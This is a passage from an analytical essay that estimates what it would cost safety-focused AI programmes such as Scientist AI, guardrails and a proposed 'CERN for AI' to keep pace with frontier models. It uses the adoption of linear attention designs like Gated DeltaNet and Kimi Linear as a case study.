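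A better method would lower the cost of parity, to $7.8 billion at a multiplier of 2.5. But richer companies would copy a method with that advantage once they understood it. An investor-backed laboratory would then lose its lead, although a safety program might have achieved its purpose.

### Adoption instead of competition

Linear attention shows that an idea can reach large models even if its inventors lack a frontier budget. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), researchers proposed it in 2016, but the leading open models still didn't use it nine years later, probably because the calculation was hard to divide among many processors.

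Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) presented a better version, Gated DeltaNet, in *Gated Delta Networks*, which Songlin Yang worked on during an internship at Nvidia. The model's running summary is a table S, which stores values under keys. Each new fragment of text changes it as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here k is the new key, v is the value to store under it, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. β controls how fully the new value replaces the old one, and α controls how much of the existing table the model keeps. With α near zero, the model clears the table, which is useful when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues also arranged the calculation in blocks that suit modern chips.

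The tests of Gated DeltaNet were small. A model with 1.3 billion parameters found a number hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for Mamba2, an earlier design. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 30 per cent. These results were enough to interest developers, but far from proof that the design would work in a leading model.

Richer companies have paid to test whether such designs scale. Alibaba Cloud announced that Qwen3-Next, Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter model, combined Gated DeltaNet with a form of full attention. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, found the model not very competitive, though it had trained on less than half as much text as the earlier Qwen3. Alibaba still scaled the design up in Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, and The Kaitchup took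 the result as evidence that the design scales well.

*Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes how the Ring-linear team used scaling experiments to choose its mix of linear and full attention. The team fitted loss curves to several versions and chose seven linear layers for each full-attention layer in one model and four in another. Some full attention seems necessary. A proof in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) indicates that adding even exponentially more linear layers gives only marginal gains.

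Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, refined Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting hybrid with full attention using the same training recipe. The model had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. The hybrid did better on every task tested and cut the memory needed for earlier text by up to 75 per cent. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 5 trillion tokens, the run would have cost about $200,000. The paper has 59 authors, so salaries probably cost much more.

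By July 2026 Moonshot had used this mechanism to build Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) claims that K3 converts computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, though that gain also reflects other changes to the design, training and data. The idea had gone from a paper with three authors to one of the largest open models in about 19 months.

MiniMax's experience shows that developers may try an idea and then drop it. Its linear layers discarded information at a fixed rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet varies what it discards depending on the text, which may explain part of the difference. The company kept looking for ways to reduce computation, and VentureBeat later reported that its M3 model would use another form of attention that needs less of it.

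Scientist AI would be much harder to adopt than hybrid attention, which saved developers money and replaced one component of a model they already knew how to train. Scientist AI requires relabelled data and a new training target, and it rules out the reinforcement learning that makes agents useful. If its multiplier is below 1, developers would also pay more for the same capability. They would probably need pressure from regulators, insurers or customers to switch.

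Developers might also take only the parts of the published method they like. For example, a company could use the Explainer to improve its forecasts but still reward the model for real-world outcomes, breaking the rule that was supposed to make the method safe.

A guardrail has better prospects because developers can add it without rebuilding their agents. They could also afford it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts safety research at about 2 per cent of the AI industry's research budgets. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $390 million a year on safety, about twice the high estimate for a guardrail program.

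### What public projects expected to pay

The closest published costings come from proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, recommended €30 billion to €35 billion over three years for a public laboratory devoted to trustworthy AI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan for running the laboratory, repeated the estimate. The think tank expected the laboratory to need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites.

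That budget is $12 billion to $14 billion a year, at least three times the high estimate for a model one year behind. But it was meant to pay for several research approaches. Divided equally among five, it would give each $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year, which is within the estimated range for such a model.

The proposed public laboratory's budget would have been roughly four times Anthropic's 2024 operating costs of $3.4 billion. But in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's costs ran at about $46 billion a year, more than three times the laboratory's budget.

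CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, and the non-profit euRobotics asked for €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business. That is about $20 billion a year, roughly what it would cost in mid-2026 to reach parity with the frontier using a method as efficient as the standard one. The EU's science advisers supported a related institute but gave no cost, and a source at the European Commission thought the most plausible start was a pilot within an existing research programme.

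Politicians announced €200 billion, which sounds larger than any of these sums. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) explains that only €20 billion was to be EU funding and the rest would come from industry and other sources, although Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* describes the full amount as earmarked by the EU. The investment is also for large computing centres, not for developing a different kind of AI.

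### Is money the constraint?

Bengio assumes in his staged plan that money would be the main obstacle after a successful demonstration. The Centre for Future Generations also stresses money, noting that DeepSeek needed billion-dollar infrastructure despite its famous efficiency. Petropoulos and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding from DeepSeek that the best-funded developer won't necessarily win, but they still ask for at least €30 billion.

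Sara Hooker, who used to lead Cohere's research lab, goes further in *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach cites two of her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*: Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 beats BLOOM with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. These comparisons are good evidence that a later small model can beat an earlier large one, but they leave out the cost of learning to build the later model. Moonshot improved its efficiency but still made K3 very large.

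Others think computing is of little use without a clear plan and the right people. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's CSC computing centre, told Research Professional News that the EU should think harder about what extra capacity would achieve. Sun thinks evaluation is the main bottleneck in developing new forms of attention. But he adds that harder tasks need far more experimental computing to give a statistically clear result, so better evaluation would cost money too. Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's largest award because he expected frontier developers to produce many of the same capabilities soon, which suggests that the constraint was time.

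LawZero currently needs a working demonstration more than it needs additional money. Its pledged funding covers the small-scale experiments and probably a first guardrail, but it has not published results from either. If the results are good, money will become the constraint, since $75 million a year is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for a separately pretrained follower. Good results would also make it easier to raise more, though LawZero, unlike AMI and Ineffable, can't offer investors a profit.

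Existing hardware is another obstacle. Hooker's earlier essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that ideas in AI often succeed because they run well on the available hardware, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. Computer Architecture Today notes that chip designers now concentrate on the large matrix multiplications that today's neural networks use most. This makes those networks' advantage harder to overcome. Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer (the standard design for language models), argues in *The Post-Transformer Era* that researchers' concentration on one architecture has left them in a "local minimum", where every small change looks worse although something better exists elsewhere.

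In the formula, a poor fit with hardware lowers the efficiency multiplier. Suppose a new design needs as many operations as the standard one but runs chips at a tenth of their peak speed instead of a quarter. Its multiplier is 0.4, and a 10 per cent share costs $4.9 billion a year instead of $1.95 billion. Software causes similar problems. Sun found that linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and lacked good ways to reuse stored parts of a conversation.

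The history of linear attention suggests that some of these disadvantages are temporary. Yang and colleagues reorganized the calculation to suit existing chips, and Moonshot wrote software for reusing stored text with K3. Such adaptations work when researchers can turn a new method into large matrix multiplications. Scientist AI uses an ordinary network architecture, so it should avoid most of the hardware disadvantage, but a design modelled closely on the brain might not.

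Slowing the frontier would reduce the price of following it. Dalrymple's gatekeeper plan relied on a related kind of restraint among rivals.

The formula can be used to estimate how much a competitor could save if frontier spending stopped growing. Suppose a program one year behind the frontier spends $3.9 billion in its first year. If frontier spending triples annually, the program spends $11.7 billion in the second year and $35.1 billion in the third, for a total of $50.7 billion. If the leaders stop increasing their spending after the first year, the program still spends $11.7 billion in the second, because it is matching models that the leaders have already built. It then spends $11.7 billion again in the third, for a total of $27.3 billion.

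That is a large saving, but the remaining cost is still far beyond any safety program's funding. The saving depends on methods continuing to become more efficient at the same rate. If a slowdown reduced research as well as spending, the program would have fewer new techniques and open models to borrow. A limit on large training runs would stop the safety program along with the leaders it follows, unless the program were exempt.
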